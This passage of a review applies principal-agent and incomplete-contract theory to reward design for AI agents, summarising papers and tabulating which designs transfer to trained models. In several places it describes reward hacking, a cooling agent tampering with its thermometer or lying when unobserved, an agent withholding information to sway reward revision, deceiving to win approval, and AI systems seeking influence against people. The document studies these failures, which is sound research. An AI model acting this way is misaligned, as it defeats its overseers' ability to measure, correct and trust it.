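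Wang and Huang's other main result concerns agents with many tools. If each tool adds one quality to check, and one in five pairs of tools adds another, then 10 tools create 19 qualities and 1,000 tools create 100,900. A designer who can check five qualities per tool would cover all of them with 10 tools, but only about 5% with 1,000.

They conclude that reward hacking grows without bound as coverage falls, but this doesn't follow from their model. The table shows the loss of value with square-root output, equal true weights, and a reward that weights the measured qualities correctly.

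| Share of qualities measured | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 4% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90% |

At λ = 0.5, the loss shrinks when the evaluation covers almost nothing, because the agent then mostly follows its absorbed preferences, which the paper's model assumes are right. At λ = 1, a limiting case that the paper excludes, the agent has no such preferences and the loss is severe. The preferences absorbed in earlier training therefore matter at least as much as coverage. The paper has no experiments, but it proposes a useful test in which the same AI model gets more tools and researchers measure the qualities that its evaluation omits.

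The real loss may exceed 90%, because the agent in this model can neglect an unmeasured quality but can't use it up. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily large losses. This happens because measured and unmeasured things draw on shared resources. For example, the agent that turns the fans off from noon makes its savings by giving up comfort. Hadfield-Menell identifies two theoretical solutions, which are to limit the agent's impact and to change its incentives as it works.

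### The reward as an incomplete contract

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are almost never complete, because people can't foresee everything, writing terms takes time, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, so designers should expect gaps instead of treating each one as a mistake.

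Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box they carry across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. A robot with the same reward faces none of these consequences and knocks the vase over.

A rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, the worker should probably break the vase to save time, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want agents that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against those actions. They describe this as a research programme and don't offer a method.

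Some techniques could partly fill the role of courts and norms. People who compare an agent's runs and correct its reward act somewhat like a court, because their judgement settles a case that the original reward didn't cover. But their judgement changes the agent's behaviour only if the designer retrains the agent. An overseer who approves or rejects each action before anyone sees its consequences is closer to a norm. A language model could also predict people's disapproval, since it has learned from a lot of text about what people condemn.

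Predicted disapproval is another proxy, so an agent trained against a fixed predictor can learn to find bad actions that the predictor accepts. Courts face similar problems, but they can interpret a contract by what the parties intended, and a worker usually can't try thousands of violations to see which ones succeed.

Planned renegotiation, in which the parties leave a term open until they know more, is one of the easier responses to incomplete contracts to copy. An employer needs the worker's consent to change the contract and may have to pay for it, while a designer can rewrite a reward without the agent's consent. However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a capable agent that expects a revision might withhold information to influence the revision.

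The other response is to give the agent a stake in the wider result, as when an owner sells a firm to its manager. The full equivalent for a trained agent would be the true reward, which the designer can't write down, but the designer can reward it for some of the wider results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size or penalised for bad publicity. Google's software once labelled Black people as gorillas, an error that would count the same as any other in a simple tally of wrong tags. But one tag rarely has a visible effect on a whole network, so the agent would get a very noisy signal.

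### Contracts as algorithms

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Several groups have added contracts to this model. They mostly assume that the agent has its own rewards or costs, so their results apply better to another firm's agent than to one the designer trains.

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat et al., 2024) studies a principal with a limited budget for changing an agent's reward. Suppose an electricity company can add up to 10 points to the reward of a building's cooling agent. One change in behaviour would lose the agent 6 points and is worth 12 to the company. Two others would lose the agent 5 points each and are worth 9 and 8. The company should use its budget to offset the two 5-point losses, which gains it 17 in total. In a long task,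 there are far too many combinations to check one by one.

The paper gives efficient algorithms for tasks whose states branch like a tree, with chance affecting which branch the agent takes, and for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no chance events. The paper leaves open the case in which either side lacks information. A designer who trains their own agent does not need such a budget.

*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of principal-agent reinforcement learning, a framework it credits to Ivanov and colleagues' *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The principal promises payments that depend on the next state, and the agent can refuse. The principal knows how the environment works, but the agent has false beliefs about it.

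Suppose an agent loses 0.3 points by working. Working produces a finished report half the time and wins a prize 10% of the time, while idling does neither. If the agent knows these odds, the principal can get it to work by promising 0.6 points for a report, and would award 0.3 on average. But if the agent believes that working wins the prize 30% of the time, the principal can instead promise 1 point for the prize and award only 0.1 on average.

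Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 small simulated tasks with five states and three actions. The principal promised a misinformed agent more than a well-informed one, but paid it less and ended up better off. In further simulations, the principal had to infer the agent's beliefs from its actions. With three steps per episode, it succeeded when the true beliefs were among its candidates, but otherwise its estimate didn't settle on one candidate.

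The paper offers no theoretical guarantees, and its agent never learns from being underpaid. A reinforcement learning agent trains on the payments it actually receives, so the principal's advantage would probably disappear over time.

*The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) examines when it helps to pay for progress. In its example, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. Preparing for a mid-term presentation costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing it. A student who passes always succeeds, while one who fails succeeds only 10% of the time without further effort.

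If the teacher promises 2 for passing and 0.1 for a working program, the student prepares and the teacher keeps 2.66 on average. If the teacher paid only for a working program, they would have to promise about 2.22 to get the student to prepare, and would keep 2.53 on average.

In the cases they analyse, interim payments help only if the interim state reveals something about the agent's earlier action. Ending the project after a bad interim result can help even when the result shows only that the project's prospects are poor. These conditions concern how much the principal has to pay, but a designer who rewards reasoning steps wants to speed up learning. The student has no way to fake a pass, whereas trained agents often find ways to collect interim rewards without making progress.

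### Exaggerating the reward

The algorithm most relevant to a designer's own agent starts from the reference policy's existing behavior. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a leader-follower game. The designer commits to a reward, and training then produces the policy that maximizes that reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. The designer can often do better by choosing a reward that differs from the user's actual preferences.

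In one example, the reference policy gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a penalty weight of 1, using these values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%, for an average value of 1.23. If the designer sets the rewards to 0 and 3 instead, the share rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

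How far should the designer exaggerate? Let u(y) be the user's value for answer y, U the average value under the resulting policy π, and β the penalty weight. If the designer raises the reward r(y) slightly, the average changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi(y)\,\big(u(y) - U\big)$$

because the answer becomes more common at the expense of all the others. This raises the average only if the answer is better than average. If rewards must lie between 0 and some bound B, the best choice is therefore B for every answer above U and 0 for every answer below it. The threshold is a baseline of an unusual kind, because it equals the average that the model itself reaches when trained against it.

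The two-answer example could mislead a designer, because keeping the original rewards of 1 and 2 and cutting the penalty weight to a third would give exactly the same policy. The threshold does more when there are many answers, because it sets a different effective strength for each prompt. The theory also assumes that the reward model measures the user's preferences correctly. If the model is a flawed proxy, exaggerating its rewards also exaggerates its errors, although the bound limits how far the policy can move.

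Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version on two 8-billion-parameter language models, using the reward to steer the models' choice of words without retraining them. On one dataset of Reddit questions, the reference policy's average score was 2.95. One steering method scored 3.10 with the original reward and 3.37 with the new one, and a second scored 3.26 and 3.40. With a simpler threshold, the average score of the reference policy's answers, the first method scored 3.18 and the second 3.30.

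The same reward model steered the answers and scored them, so higher scores are not surprising. A separate judge, GPT-4, rated the new method's answers at least as good as those from the original reward in 67% of comparisons. But that figure counts ties in the new method's favour, so an equally good method would also score above 50%.

### Rewards modelled on social instincts

Guilt and shame discourage people from exploiting gaps in contracts, even when nobody is watching. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants to understand how the brain produces such motives and to use the same principles in reward design. In *Reward Function Design*, he objects to rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and its effects, which he calls "behaviorist". Under such rewards, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, so an agent may learn to lie when nobody can tell. The cooling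 agent loses points for tampering with the thermometer only if someone detects it.

In Byrnes's account, human rewards also respond to thoughts. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, and they feel a little pride when they imagine a friend approving of what they are doing. He thinks that, roughly, inborn detectors respond to faces and voices, and another part of the brain learns to predict these responses while people are present. When nobody is present, this part stops learning but still produces rewards whenever the person thinks about someone, so people don't learn that harming absent friends brings no penalty.

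To copy this, a designer would need a reward that depends on the agent's internal representations and a rule for when to stop updating it. Byrnes doesn't provide either and says he lacks a full answer. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, and he is mainly concerned with future systems that learn as the brain does.

He also points out problems. If the designer limits updates, what the agent ends up wanting can depend on the order of its experiences. A desire for approval can lead to deception, because an agent may plan how to impress people. If a reward penalises certain thoughts, the agent might learn to represent them differently, much as the model in the loan experiment learned to encode nationality in its tone.

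### What agency theory implies about AI risk

Researchers also disagree about whether economics offers evidence on catastrophic risk. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a future in which machine learning makes society better at achieving what it can measure, while some AI systems come to seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this future would require enormous agency rents, and that economists usually find modest ones. An agency rent is what an agent gains because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. In the earlier example of an agent that answers a user's questions, the rent was 14 of about 62 points.

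*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* reports Christiano's reply that the rents could be of ordinary size, and that the main loss would come later, if AI systems used their accumulated wealth to compete or fight with people. Economic models estimate the size of a rent but don't cover what the agent does with it afterwards.

A capable agent may find a harmful action that the designer never considered. Most economic models exclude this possibility because they assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett gives the example of a principal who rewards lower carbon dioxide levels and knows only about carbon capture. If a chemical reaction could also lower those levels but would kill everyone, the reward encourages the agent to trigger it. Garrett suggests that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion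 is obvious, not because it is unlikely.

The essay lists other assumptions that may fail. Most models have a principal at least as capable as the agent, and the essay reports finding only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. This is easy in training, where the designer's code assigns the points, but Stuart Armstrong argues that human institutions might not be able to enforce a contract with advanced AI.

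Economic models also assume that agents work for pay. According to the essay, this is a minor problem because computing power could replace wages. That may be true for an agent that already wants computing power, but not in training, where the reward helps create the agent's wants.

The essay concludes that existing models provide little evidence for or against either scenario. New models might still help estimate the rents. Rents should be higher when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and lower when agents that are easy to copy compete with each other.

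### Which designs transfer

The table covers the designs in this section along with three from earlier ones.

| Design | Condition it needs | Does a trained agent meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the result | The agent has its own costs, and payment costs the principal something | Only if someone else owns the agent | Theory and small experiments with a simple learning agent |
| Peer benchmark | The agent can't affect its peers' results | Depends on the task; it reduces noise, but the agent needs no insurance | Data on executives; one language-model experiment on rewards that depend on the group |
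| Target fixed in advance | The designer can commit to it | Yes, for a whole training run | Theory, and studies of workers and factories |
| Weak reward on the measured task | The agent already values the unmeasured task | Partly for a pretrained model, not for one trained from scratch | Theory; Wang and Huang report no experiments |
| Stake in the wider result | The agent's actions visibly affect that result | Sometimes, but the signal is often noisy | Argument by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield |
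| Planned renegotiation | The designer can revise the reward in time, and the agent can't influence the revision | Usually in training, less surely after deployment | Theory, and simulations of repeated reward correction |
| Norms and courts | The agent predicts disapproval and counts it as a cost | Prediction is plausible, but the designer has to build in the cost | Research proposal |
| Payments on a budget | The agent has its own reward, and payments are scarce | Only if someone else owns the agent | Algorithms for two kinds of task, with simulations |
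| Payment for progress | Interim results reveal earlier actions, and the agent can't fake them | Depends on the task | Proofs by Zhang and Fang; step rewards improved results on maths problems |
| Exaggerated reward | A KL penalty holds the agent back, and the reward model is accurate | Often the first, less surely the second | Tests by Wang and colleagues that steered language models without training them |
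| Contract based on the agent's false beliefs | The agent doesn't correct its beliefs | Probably not for long if it keeps training | Small simulations by Yılmaz and colleagues |
| Rewards for thoughts | The designer can identify the relevant thoughts inside the agent | No established method | Hypothesis about human social instincts |
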